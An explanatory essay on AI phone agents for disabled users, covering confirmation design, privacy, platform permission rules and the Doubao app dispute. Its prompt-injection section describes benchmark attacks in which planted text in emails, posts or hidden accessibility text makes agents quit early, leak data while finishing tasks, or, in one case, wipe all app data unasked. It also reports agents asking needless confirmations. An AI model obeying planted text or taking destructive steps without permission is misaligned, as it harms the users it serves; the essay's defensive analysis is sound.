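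For a switch user, a few unnecessary questions can cancel out all the time an agent saves. The man in the earlier example needs 0.95 seconds to react, and his phone highlights each item for 1.5 seconds. If "Approve" is the second item in the scan, he needs about 3.4 seconds to choose it. One approval adds little delay, but eight would take 27 seconds, and he could order the tablets himself in about half a minute. Someone who writes two words per minute would need a minute to answer "five milligrams", so the agent should offer her a list of answers instead of a blank text box.

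A blind person has to listen to each question. She may also lose her place if the agent moves the screen reader's focus to a pop-up and doesn't move it back.

**Habitual approval** is the other danger. Suppose the agent gets one order in 20 wrong. If it asks once, just before paying, one confirmation in 20 gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. If it asks before each of eight taps, and each wrong order contains only one wrong tap, that falls to one confirmation in 160. After months of hearing only correct details, many people would probably say "yes" before the agent had finished speaking. No published study appears to have measured how quickly this happens with phone agents, but the habit is similar to accepting cookie notices without reading them.

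OpenAI evidently considers excessive caution a fault too. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the unwanted behaviours the company looks for in its models.

A simple formula shows when a question is worth asking. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead anyway, and *c* the cost of answering, including time and annoyance. The agent should ask if

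pL > c

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. Here are some invented values.

| Decision | Loss if wrong | Ask if the chance of error exceeds, when an answer costs $0.20 | Ask if the chance of error exceeds, when an answer costs $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour of sparkling water | $1 | 20% | 60% |
| Strength of tablets | $100 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The person in the last column, who might be a switch user, usually has good reason to let the agent pick a flavour. But the agent should still ask her about the tablets unless it is almost certain. An agent that simply asked slower users fewer questions might skip important questions as well as trivial ones.

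The formula assumes that the user catches every mistake she hears. If she catches only a fraction *h* of them, the question is worth *hpL*, which may be too little to justify interrupting her. Asking about trivial matters can lower *h*, which makes the important questions less useful too.

### What the user needs to hear before approving

Criterion 3.3.4 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2 already requires safeguards on web pages where people make payments or legal commitments, change or delete their stored data, or submit test answers. At least one of three conditions must be met: the user can reverse the submission, the site checks her entries and lets her correct errors, or she can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

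A pharmacy can satisfy this criterion with a page that shows the whole order above the "Place order" button. But an agent can tap through that page in seconds without any benefit to the user, so it has to let her review the order first. The criterion also leaves out most personal messages, which can do as much harm as a wrong purchase, so developers need a longer list of actions that require approval.

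*Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* suggests how to present such a review by voice. Its participants repeatedly wanted to double-check a product before it went into the cart, because speech leaves nothing on a screen to look back at. They could comfortably handle about three options at a time, and they wanted to hear the name, price and rating first, then ask for the rest if they needed it. They found open-ended questions harder than a preview of the choices, such as the styles of jeans available.

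The researchers recommend that agents double-check selections with statements instead of questions. This works for adding items to a cart, because a shopper who hears "I've added the grey jeans" can object if that's wrong and otherwise doesn't have to answer. For a payment, the agent needs an explicit yes. The study can't show how to ask for one, because it didn't cover payment and all the participants had lost their sight later in life.

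Suppose the agent has filled the woman's basket at the pharmacy. A poor confirmation would be:

> Your amlodipine is ready to order. Continue?

She would hear the same words if the agent had tapped the wrong "Reorder" button. A better one would be:

> Nothing is ordered yet. Your basket has one box of amlodipine, 5 milligrams, 28 tablets. It will go to 12 Mill Lane by Thursday. The total is 14 dollars, including 5 for delivery. Free delivery would arrive on Saturday. Do you want to cancel, change something, or place the order?

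This takes perhaps 15 seconds to hear, and it lets her catch the wrong strength, an old address or an unexpected charge. She also learns about the free delivery while she can still choose it, and about any box of 10 mg tablets left in the basket from an earlier attempt. For a message, the details to confirm are the recipient and the exact words.

The agent has to read these details from the basket, because her approval is worthless if the agent only repeats its own plan. Her approval should apply only to what she heard. If the price rises or the pharmacy substitutes another brand before the agent presses the button, the agent should ask again.

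The user needs enough time to answer, and silence should never count as a yes. Refusing should be at least as easy as approving. In a switch scan, "Cancel" should come before "Approve" so that pressing too early doesn't approve the action. People with dysarthria need an alternative to speaking, or a short fixed phrase that the phone recognises reliably. After a refusal, the agent should say what remains from the unfinished task, such as tablets still in the basket.

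An undo period helps a user who approves an order too quickly and then realises that the address was wrong. The agent could wait ten minutes before placing a pharmacy order, or tell the user how long the pharmacy allows for cancellations. The period has to be long enough for someone who uses a switch or needs to check with a screen reader. Delaying a message is also much safer than recalling one, because the recipient may read it within seconds.

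### Approving routine purchases in advance

After a year of identical orders, the woman may reasonably tell the agent to reorder her tablets every month without asking. This stretches the idea of confirmation, because she would be approving orders before their details exist. Refusing would be paternalistic, though, since pharmacies and shops already offer subscriptions. Twelve needless confirmations a year would also encourage her to stop listening to them.

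The approval should have limits that the software can check. She could allow one box of 5 mg tablets every 28 days, sent to her home, for no more than $15, and renew the arrangement every six months. Using slots like ReInAgent's, the agent could store these limits, check the basket against them and stop if anything fell outside them. The limit of one box would also protect someone with memory problems who asks for the same tablets twice.

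These checks can't catch a change that happens outside the app. If her doctor tells her to stop taking amlodipine, the basket will still match her instructions. The agent should tell her about each order a day or two beforehand and make it easy to cancel. She wouldn't have to answer, so this would take much less effort than a monthly confirmation, but it would fail if she missed the message.

Advance approval works less well for messages than for a weekly order, which has the same contents each time. A person who lets an agent "reply to my sister as usual" hasn't approved any particular words.

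### When somebody else says yes

The agent has just read out the order when a visitor in the room answers another question with "yes". If the phone accepts any voice, the agent may buy the tablets. A television, a child, or a caregiver who wants to make the decision for her could cause the same problem.

Requiring a longer phrase, such as "place the pharmacy order", would prevent most accidental approvals, but it would not stop another person from deliberately approving the order. The phone could accept only its owner's voice, but speech varies from day to day, and a system trained mainly on typical speech might often reject a person with dysarthria. Accepting only the owner's voice would also shut out people who want someone else to speak for them, as some deaf people may when a voice assistant doesn't understand their speech.

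A bystander is less likely to give a physical response by accident than a spoken one. A blind user could double-tap the screen, and a switch user could press the switch. Someone who can do neither would still need a voice option. The best solution is probably to let each person choose in advance how to confirm and whether a named helper may approve actions, and to keep an undo period in case the wrong person answers.

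Reading the order aloud can also tell everyone nearby what medicine she takes. *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* didn't examine noisy places or privacy in public. On a bus, the agent could send the details to her headphones or braille display, or hold the order until she gets home. It shouldn't leave out the drug's name and strength, because she needs both to check the order before approving it.

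## Deceptive content and private data on the screen

Strangers can influence a phone agent through the text on the screen. They write much of that text, including advertisements, reviews and messages, and the agent has to read it to do its work. The same screens contain private information, which many agents send to a company's computers.

### Prompt injection, scams and malicious apps

Suppose the woman who takes amlodipine asks her agent to reorder it and email her sister the delivery date. The agent may also read an advertisement in the pharmacy app and several emails from strangers. The model receives all of this text along with her request and can't reliably distinguish her instructions from other people's. If one of the emails contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out.

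In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent reads, and the agent mistakes that text for an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the phone. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text can arrive in a notification, a web page, a calendar entry or the notes attached to a contact.

An ordinary scam, such as a message claiming that a bank account is locked, works only if the user believes it. A malicious app misuses its permissions on the phone, and it can do so without fooling the agent. Prompt injection fools the agent through text that the agent reads on the screen. It doesn't require a gullible user or new software, so anyone who can post a review or send an email can attempt it.

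Some content misleads an agent without giving it instructions. *DECEPTICON* (2025) classifies "dark patterns", designs meant to trick people, such as fees that appear only at checkout or extras already in the basket. It distinguishes them from advertising, which tries to persuade people but is not supposed to deceive them. An agent that overlooks a ticked box could buy delivery insurance the user never wanted.

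### Why a blind user may not notice

A sighted person watching the agent might see it open an unfamiliar email in the middle of a pharmacy order. A blind person is less likely to notice, for the same reasons that an agent's other mistakes are hard to catch by ear.

*SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing, argues that blind people may be less susceptible to fraudulent emails, because most attackers don't design them for blind readers. Clues that sighted people overlook can be obvious when the email is read aloud. But a blind person loses this advantage if the agent processes the email itself and reports only that their order is complete.

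A sighted person can't see hidden text in the accessibility tree, but someone using TalkBack to go through the page might hear it. If an agent reads the page for them, neither is likely to learn that the text is there.

### Agents misled by ordinary content

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, tested how phone agents respond to misleading text in places where apps let strangers write, such as posts and product descriptions. They built a tool that changes this text in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree while an agent is working. They gave seven agents 58 tasks in eight apps on a simulated phone.

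A bare instruction such as "click here" misled the agents 9.8% of the time on average. Text that people had written to suit the task or to look like a system message misled them 28.8% of the time. Such text worked best when it was meant to make the agent stop early, succeeding 43% of the time. A blind user might then hear that the task was finished or impossible and have no reason to doubt it.

In one test, the agent's task was to delete a single recipe. It read a false message that the task could not be done, decided that the app was broken and tried to fix it by clearing all the app's data. This deleted every recipe, and the agent did not ask for permission first.

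Liu and colleagues also used 840 single-step tasks based on screenshots from 14 commercial apps. GPT-4o followed the misleading text 29% of the time when it had only the accessibility tree and 44% when it also had the screenshot. So screenshots can make agents easier to mislead, even though they help agents work around missing labels.

These results predate current models. The agents were also weak, completing only about a quarter of the tasks even without misleading text.

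### Newer phone benchmarks

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. They hid harmful instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored files and the results of outside tools. The user's request was always harmless. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent never reached the hidden instructions.

| Model | Followed the planted text, at least partly | Resisted it and completed the task |
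|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 40.4% | 47.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at working across apps but also the easiest to mislead. The last two models, which specialise in operating phones, may look safer than they are because they failed more often before reaching the planted text. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) addresses this problem by starting each test at one of 700 moments when an agent's next action matters for safety. This can separate bad judgement from an inability to act.

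Most of the six models readily disclosed private information or fabricated content. Only Gemini 3 Pro was especially prone to causing financial harm. All six are now out of date.

The agents in *Not an A11y* rely mainly on the accessibility tree, as screen readers do. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials with two agent frameworks and two fairly small models that anyone can download. In most trials, the planted text was an instruction to abandon the task and find the phone's build number, a harmless way to test whether the attack worked.

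| Framework | With Gemma 4 | With Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use | 75% | 15% |

MobileRun also did well in tests of ordinary phone tasks, so a high completion rate does not show that an agent can resist deception. Attacks using text that appeared only in the accessibility tree succeeded in 40% to 95% of trials, depending on the combination. Adding screenshots helped only sometimes. Each attack had only five trials per configuration, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

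*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tested agents against a more persistent attacker. It contains 83 test cases in 12 apps. Ready-made attacks from earlier benchmarks succeeded 6.8% of the time against an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate rose to 85.1% when software could observe the agent and revise each attack up to 15 times.

The higher figure is for attacks adapted to the agent, so it is not the chance that an average malicious message will work. To adapt an attack, an attacker would have to practise on the same agent doing a similar task, which takes effort but is possible with a public product. The lower figure still gives a false sense of security, because it covers only unadapted attacks.

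The user may also not notice the attack. When an attack stole data or made an unwanted change during a task that the Gemini agent could normally complete, the agent still finished the task 68% of the time. The woman could check her order history, see that the right tablets were going to the right address, and never learn that the agent had also sent her details to a stranger.

Ten people who rated a sample of the successful attacks scored the content's appearance 4.3 to 4.7 out of five for authenticity, but the actions it requested only 3.2 to 3.4 for plausibility. A blind user might therefore have a fair chance of recognising such an attack if she heard what the agent was about to do.

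### Recent progress

Some of the latest models resist prompt injection much better, at least in web browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported in July that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in the company's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic safety document, notes a further improvement.

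Results from February were much worse. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly describes low failure rates for attacks through the chat, but higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.

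Nobody appears to have published results for Opus 5 or other recent leading models on these phone benchmarks. These newer models would probably do better than the ones in the tables, but we can't tell how much better from a browser score. OpenAI said last December that the problem may never be fully solved.

### What the defences cost a disabled user

**Limiting the agent to certain apps** means it reads text from fewer strangers and can do less damage. In *MobileProbe*, adapted attacks on the Gemini agent succeeded in 91% of tasks that used several apps and 78% of those that used one. But the user then has to fetch any sign-in code herself. This takes a sighted person a few seconds, while a switch user has to scan through two apps. A ban on banking apps matters less to people who already keep agents away from their accounts.

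**Separating instructions from content** would burden users less. Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that the agent track where each piece of text came from and never let text from a web page or notification change its plan without the user's permission. Users need to be able to give that permission because they sometimes want the agent to follow what's on the screen. Someone who types slowly might say "do what my sister asked in her message" to avoid retyping the request. The agent could read the message aloud and ask whether to follow it.

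Making the separation work is difficult. Deivasigamani and colleagues have not tested their proposal across their benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of misleading text, but it still followed such text 33% of the time. The rate was 46% after ordinary training and 28% with no extra training.

A simpler version is to tell the model not to trust what it reads on the screen. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5 from 51.6% to 37.0%. The share of tasks it completed safely barely changed, but the share in which it resisted the attack and then got stuck rose from 2% to 16%. This is an improvement for someone who can finish the order herself. Someone who has no other way to order is still better off than if the agent had followed the attacker's instructions, but she doesn't get her tablets. Every test task contained an attack,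 so the results don't show whether the warning also makes an agent give up on tasks without one.

Asking users to confirm consequential actions could work better against prompt injection than against ordinary mistakes. A tired listener may miss an incorrect "10 milligrams" in an otherwise correct order, but will probably notice a request to email her prescriptions to an unknown address. The confirmation has to take these details from the action itself, because a misled model may describe it wrongly. Confirmation can't prevent attacks that make an agent stop early, since there is no action to approve.

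*CORA* (2026) describes existing defences as a choice between fragile rules, expensive automated judges and burdensome confirmations. One compromise is to ask the user for approval only when an action has no obvious connection to the request. An agent placing a pharmacy order would then need approval to open the phone's settings, but not to open the basket.

**Blocking the agent from sensitive screens**, such as those showing passwords or bank details, protects the user even if the agent is misled. But the user must then handle those screens without the agent, which is little help to someone who uses a switch and can't type a password in the time the bank allows. It would help them more if the phone could fill in the password without showing it to the agent.

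**Monitoring** can catch attacks that leave the main task intact. Jin and colleagues recommend watching for unexpected data transfers, whether or not the agent completed its task. Any warning has to reach the user in a form she can use. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), legally blind people responded well to spoken warnings. But when the system wrongly labelled a call as a scam, their screen readers didn't speak the real caller ID, so they had no chance to accept a legitimate call. A phone agent should therefore explain what triggered a warning and let the user continue.

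### What an agent may see or say aloud

An agent may collect a lot of private information while doing exactly what the user asked, so it can expose that information without being misled.

| Information | Where the agent may find it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Prescriptions, appointment reminders | Other people learn about an illness |
| Money | Bank balances, card details, past orders | Fraud or unwanted attention |
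| One-time codes | Text messages, notifications | Someone who has the password can sign in |
| Other people's messages | Chats, email previews | The sender never agreed to share them |
| Habits and contacts | Search history, app icons, calendars | A company can build a profile of the user |

*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much someone could learn from an agent's screenshots. The researchers recorded tasks in 16 apps and planted 2,960 pieces of information about 50 invented people. Each recording contained about 11 screenshots and seven to ten personal details. They asked five models to find the details and work out a profile of the person.

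GPT-5-mini, the most successful model, found 75% of the planted details and got up to 71% of the profile right. Names and phone numbers were easier to find than habits, which the model had to piece together from several screens. Newer models could probably infer more. The study shows what a company or a thief could learn from the screenshots, but it doesn't show that any company uses them this way.

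Many agents run on models in the cloud, so each screenshot goes to the model's provider. Cen and colleagues note that, by default, providers may keep this data for up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse, and may keep some stored conversations longer. A sighted person can close a private message before asking for help, but a blind person may not realise that a notification has appeared over a pharmacy app and will be in the screenshot.

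Speech exposes information to people nearby. *Broken Access* (2026) cites a study of 14 people that found concerns about eavesdropping on screen readers. Many blind people take steps to protect their privacy. Participants in *How Blind and Low-Vision Users Manage Their Passwords* (2025) turned on the screen curtain, and most wore at least one earbud. Some also expected that sighted people wouldn't understand their screen reader at the speed they used.

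A spoken conversation with an agent weakens these protections. If the user wears an earbud, people nearby can't hear the agent's answer, but they can still hear the user say "reorder my amlodipine". Typing the request avoids this for people who can type easily. An agent should avoid reading one-time codes aloud when it can enter them directly.

### Compared with giving someone the PIN

Many disabled people already share their phones with a relative or paid helper. *Inclusive by design* (2025) cites research that found blind and low-vision people tend to be less guarded about privacy around people close to them, and that most don't protect their mobile devices with a password. *Assessing Inconspicuous Smartphone Authentication for Blind People* (Marques, Carriço and Guerreiro, 2015) warns that people nearby can see or hear a PIN, so even someone who uses one may reveal it by accident.

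A helper who knows the PIN can usually open anything on the phone, including years of old messages, even while the owner is asleep. An agent restricted to the pharmacy app sees much less. A stranger at a technology company is also less likely than a relative to mention the owner's prescriptions to the family.

On the other hand, a helper remembers only some of what he reads, while a company may keep an exact copy. If she stops trusting him, she can change the PIN, but she can't personally check that a company has deleted her screenshots. A helper is also unlikely to obey an instruction in a product review, although a convincing scam could fool him. A dishonest helper harms the few people he works for, but one successful attack on a popular agent could affect thousands.

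No published study appears to compare how often agents and human helpers misuse or leak private information. The choice between them depends partly on whom the user wants to keep information from. A woman whose relatives control her money may reasonably prefer an agent, even if the company behind it can see her bank balance. Someone with a trusted human assistant may prefer that person's help to keep the same information out of the cloud.

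### Processing on the device

If the model runs on the phone, the screenshots can stay there, and the provider has no copy to keep or lose. This removes one of the main disadvantages of an agent compared with a helper. The pharmacy still sees the order, people nearby can hear the agent's voice, and anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the agent's records.

Running the model on the phone also doesn't prevent prompt injection. A misled agent can still email private data to a stranger. Models small enough to run on a phone may be easier to mislead. In *MobileProbe*, ready-made attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time against a small model of this kind, about five times as often as against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model also completed only 26.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.6% for Gemini. A blind user who chose it for privacy would encounter more failures and have to do more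 work to check for them.

As a compromise, the phone can remove private details before sending a screenshot to a larger model. *CAPED* (2026) describes a software layer that releases only what the task needs. Cen and colleagues tested a similar method, which covers sensitive areas that are irrelevant to the task. It reduced successful profiling by up to 58% and the agent's performance by about 8%. For the woman's order, the phone could hide her bank notifications and her sister's messages but would still have to send the name and strength of her tablets.

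## Who may let an AI agent control a phone

The woman who takes amlodipine may be happy to let an agent read her prescriptions and place her orders, but her consent isn't enough, because an agent can need up to four permissions.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The phone's owner | Whether the agent may act for her, and in which apps |
| The operating system's | Google, Apple or the phone's maker | Whether the agent can read and operate other apps |
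| The app store's | Usually Google or Apple | Whether a developer may distribute the agent there |
| The app owner's | The pharmacy | Whether the app accepts orders from an agent |

She can have some of these permissions without the others. She might choose an agent from a small developer that Google doesn't allow in the Play Store. The agent that came with her phone doesn't need the store's approval, but it may not work with the pharmacy's app. If it does, the pharmacy could still lock her account for using it. Malware can have only the first two permissions, because a criminal can trick her into granting access that Android makes available.

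### Why accessibility services are necessary and dangerous

Android normally prevents one app from reading or controlling another, so a game can't see a bank balance. Accessibility services are an exception because a screen reader has to read every app, including the bank's, and a switch user's scanning tool has to press buttons in all of them. Android couldn't remove this access without disabling the tools that make phones usable for many disabled people.

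Thieves also want this access, and *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how they get it. A malicious app gives the user a false reason to turn on its accessibility service. It can then start transfers from a banking app, record what the user types, draw a fake sign-in screen over a real one and grant itself more permissions. Some of the malware targets Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system.

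Lee (2026), in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*, writes for Google that such apps "remain a primary vector" for fraud and scams and can block attempts to uninstall them. Lee gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many people lose money this way. Google has added several defences in recent years. Developers can hide sensitive parts of an app from services that aren't accessibility tools. Android also stops people from granting accessibility permissions during some phone calls, because a scammer may be telling them what to press. This could occasionally hinder a helpline talking a blind customer through setting up an agent.

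### Google Play's rule on autonomous apps

In October 2025, Google announced a stricter rule for apps in its store, effective January 28, 2026. According to Google's *Preview*, a page on policy changes, developers can't use the accessibility service for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions", which is nearly a definition of a phone agent. Google's reasons are that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

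Apps may still follow fixed rules that a person has written. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* gives the pattern "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". For example, an app may tap a pharmacy's "Reorder" button on the first of every month, but it may not work out for itself what to do if the pharmacy moves the button.

Verified accessibility tools are exempt, so they may act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. Screen readers, switch systems, braille systems, voice-based input for people with motor impairments and tools for people with cognitive impairments can all qualify.

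An app does not qualify just because it sometimes helps disabled people. Google's example is a voice-activated assistant for the general public that helps people with motor impairments in some situations. Google would therefore allow an agent designed for blind people but not one designed for everybody, even if both used the same model and had the same abilities.

**The main argument for this line** is that it helps prevent fraud. Almost any assistant helps some disabled people, so a looser test would open the accessibility service to nearly every agent, and a criminal could easily claim to pass it. Reviewers can also check who an app is for. Google says the app's store description should make the intended users obvious. A developer who has studied how blind people use phones is also more likely to have thought about spoken confirmations and where the screen reader's focus ends up.

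**The case against it** is that disabled people often do well with ordinary products. Commenting on smart glasses in 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind saw promise in Google's Gemini, a mainstream assistant, because people new to technology could complete tasks by speaking instead of using a screen reader. A general assistant may also be cheaper and stay available longer than a specialised one with few customers. People who don't think of themselves as disabled may never look for a disability app.

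The rule also sorts apps by purpose, which is a poor guide to whether an agent is safe. On Google's form for accessibility tools, developers must state which disabilities the app serves, who its users are and how it uses the service, and they must submit a short video. The published questions don't cover how often an agent makes mistakes or whether it asks the user before paying. A verified agent for blind people therefore has more freedom than an agent for the general public, even if it is less reliable and less careful.

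Google requires other apps that use the service to explain on screen what data they collect and get the user's agreement. It exempts accessibility tools from this rule, although they must still follow its general policy on user data. The exemption makes sense for a screen reader, which obviously needs to read the screen, but much less so for an agent that sends pictures of the screen to a company's servers, because a blind user has no obvious way of knowing that it does.

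Google is right to keep a strict test for unrestricted access to every app, because malware abuses that access. But it could also offer general assistants narrower access, such as to a few apps the user chooses, with a mandatory stop before payments. It already has a system much like this for assistants that come with the phone.

### What Android 17 changed

The store's rule covers what developers may distribute. Android 17, this year's version, adds a restriction on the phone itself, but only for people who turn on Advanced Protection. Google aims this mode at people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists and public officials.

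Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* tested the restriction on a Pixel 9a in March. With Advanced Protection on, the phone refused to give accessibility access to dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups. If such an app already has access, Android revokes that access. In October, Lee confirmed that Android 17 lets only verified accessibility tools use the service in this mode.

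A blind journalist can therefore turn on Advanced Protection and keep her screen reader. She can also keep a verified agent for blind people, but not a general-purpose agent that relies on the accessibility service, even if she installed it from outside the Play Store. To give that agent access, she would have to turn Advanced Protection off.

Advanced Protection is now easier to turn off temporarily. Until this month, people could not switch off most of its protections individually. Keverenge (2026), in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection*, reports that the December update lets users pause the whole mode for three hours, after which it turns itself back on. If the pause also lifts the limit on accessibility services, the journalist could use an unverified agent for one order during that time. But a scammer could also talk someone into pausing the mode, and three hours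 is long enough to empty a bank account.

### Gemini's task automation

Google's own phone agent works through Computer Control, the invisible second screen that, according to Android Developers, only a preinstalled assistant can use. Because the agent doesn't use the accessibility service, it doesn't need an exemption. Google can therefore offer the woman a general agent, but an independent developer can't do so through either the accessibility service or Computer Control.

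The argument for this is security. Only the manufacturer can install such an assistant, so a stranger can't talk her into installing a malicious one, and she still has to approve the agent's access to an app. But manufacturers and Google decide which agents she can choose from. If none of them makes an agent that works well with a switch, a better one from a small company still can't use Computer Control.

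Gemini's list of apps has grown quickly. Siddiqui reports that task automation began in March with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July, Google said it was expanding support to more than 40. The list Siddiqui found on Google's servers in November had 134 entries, 20 of them only on a test version of Android. Each entry includes the app's digital certificate, so a fake copy of a listed app won't work.

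Gemini can automate only apps on the list, so in India it can order from the food-delivery app Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy. It can't yet automate some listed apps, such as Microsoft Word and Outlook. Google promotes this automation for rides, travel, tickets, shopping and food, which leaves out much of what disabled people need help with, such as benefit forms and medical appointments.

App owners seem to have little say. Android Developers says apps need no changes to work with Computer Control, and describes no way for their owners to refuse. Its page *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* contrasts Computer Control with functions that an app's developer builds for agents, and describes the preinstalled assistant as "in control" when it uses the screen. A company that publishes a function has clearly agreed to let agents use it, but companies on Google's list may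 not have agreed to let agents use their apps.

The user keeps more control with Gemini. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had to approve each app separately in a pop-up. He could watch Gemini work in a window, stop it or take over. It found him a ride to the airport and checked whether prices were unusually high, then filled a grocery basket and repeated an old coffee order after some back-and-forth. It left the final review and payment to him. Google's earlier announcement of the feature on the Android Developers Blog (2026) described similar controls, along with notifications about the task's progress.

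No published test appears to show whether AI phone agents work with TalkBack. Google's *What's new with TalkBack 16.0* describes links between Gemini and the screen reader. A TalkBack user can ask Gemini to describe a picture or the current screen and ask follow-up questions, but these features don't operate apps.

Anyone testing task automation with TalkBack should start with the steps the user has to do: finding the pop-up and approving the app, following the task, stopping it if necessary and completing the checkout. Progress notifications may be fairly easy to follow, since TalkBack can read text. The live window and the checkout are less certain to work, especially if the payment button has no label.

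### What Apple offers

iOS doesn't let an agent from the App Store read the pharmacy's app and tap through it, even if the user wants it to, because Apple gives outside developers no equivalent of Android's accessibility service.

VoiceOver, Switch Control and Voice Control can operate other apps because Apple built them into the iPhone, but the user must direct each step. For longer tasks, developers can use Apple's App Intents system to offer particular actions to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and to Shortcuts, its automation app. The pharmacy could offer "reorder prescription" this way. If it doesn't, the woman can't grant that access herself.

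This protects iPhone owners from most of the fraud that Android's accessibility services make possible. It also prevents anyone outside Apple from building a phone-wide agent for, say, people who use symbols to communicate. On Android, a developer could apply to have such an agent verified as an accessibility tool.

### Doubao and the apps that refused it

Google has mostly introduced its agent a few apps at a time. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took a bolder approach when it launched the Nubia M153 on December 1, 2025. The prototype phone, made with the manufacturer ZTE, had ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that a demonstration video showed Doubao comparing prices across rival shopping apps and booking restaurants.

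Doubao's access came from the phone's maker. Lü (2026) explains in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行*, a hands-on report for the business news outlet Yicai, that the assistant used INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission for simulating taps. Only software digitally signed by the manufacturer can have this permission, so Doubao was in effect part of the operating system. ByteDance said that users authorised this access and could interrupt the agent, according to *豆包手机助手*, DoNews' running list of news about the assistant.

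Doubao therefore had permission from the user and the operating system, and didn't need an app store's, but it didn't have permission from the app owners. Within days, people who had used it with WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, were logged out. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025) reports that the payment service Alipay, the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, and the food-delivery app Ele.me also imposed limits. Some users' accounts locked when Doubao tried to pay, buy something or sign in.

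ByteDance backed down almost immediately. By December 6, it had removed Doubao's control of WeChat, suspended its use with banking and payment apps, and stopped it from playing competitive games or collecting rewards meant for human users. Chen Tang, a 21-year-old freelancer and early buyer, said he could still sign in to his apps by hand, but that when the assistant tried to control the apps, they limited or flagged his accounts.

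In comments published by Singapore Management University, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham said he was surprised that ZTE had given the assistant such deep access without app developers' consent. He was also concerned about who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake without the user's explicit approval. He said apps have a commercial motive to block agents, because people who use agents spend less time in apps and see fewer advertisements. He suggested that apps might charge agents for access or share revenue with them.

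In September, ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia NaviX Ultra, with phone control still in beta (TechNode, *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*, 2026). The release includes a protocol called SAEP, which lets an app's owner accept or refuse automation for the whole app, particular pages or particular actions, such as posting or deleting.

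For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and others whose owners had agreed. After that, ByteDance planned to add apps whose owners hadn't replied, in an order based on risk. It promised that Doubao would never operate an app whose owner had refused.

By mid-October, ByteDance's list of apps that had rejected Doubao had 151 entries, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. Of these apps, 65 had links to WeChat's owner Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to the delivery company Meituan. Meituan's food delivery had been one of the services that still worked well with Doubao in December 2025. Two large banks and all three of China's main telecom operators also declined. The list doesn't include the owners' reasons.

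When Lü asked Doubao for a hot latte in her test, it couldn't order through Taobao's delivery service or the shopping app JD. It suggested ByteDance's own app Douyin, chose a coffee shop there and left the payment to her. It refused to send a WeChat message because WeChat might suspend her account, but it could order a car from Caocao, a ride-hailing company that had agreed to take part.

A sighted customer who dislikes being steered to Douyin can open Taobao and order the coffee there. Someone who depends on the agent may have to use the shop ByteDance offers, which gives both companies too much influence over what she buys. Taobao's refusal may hurt a rival, but it also leaves her with fewer shops.

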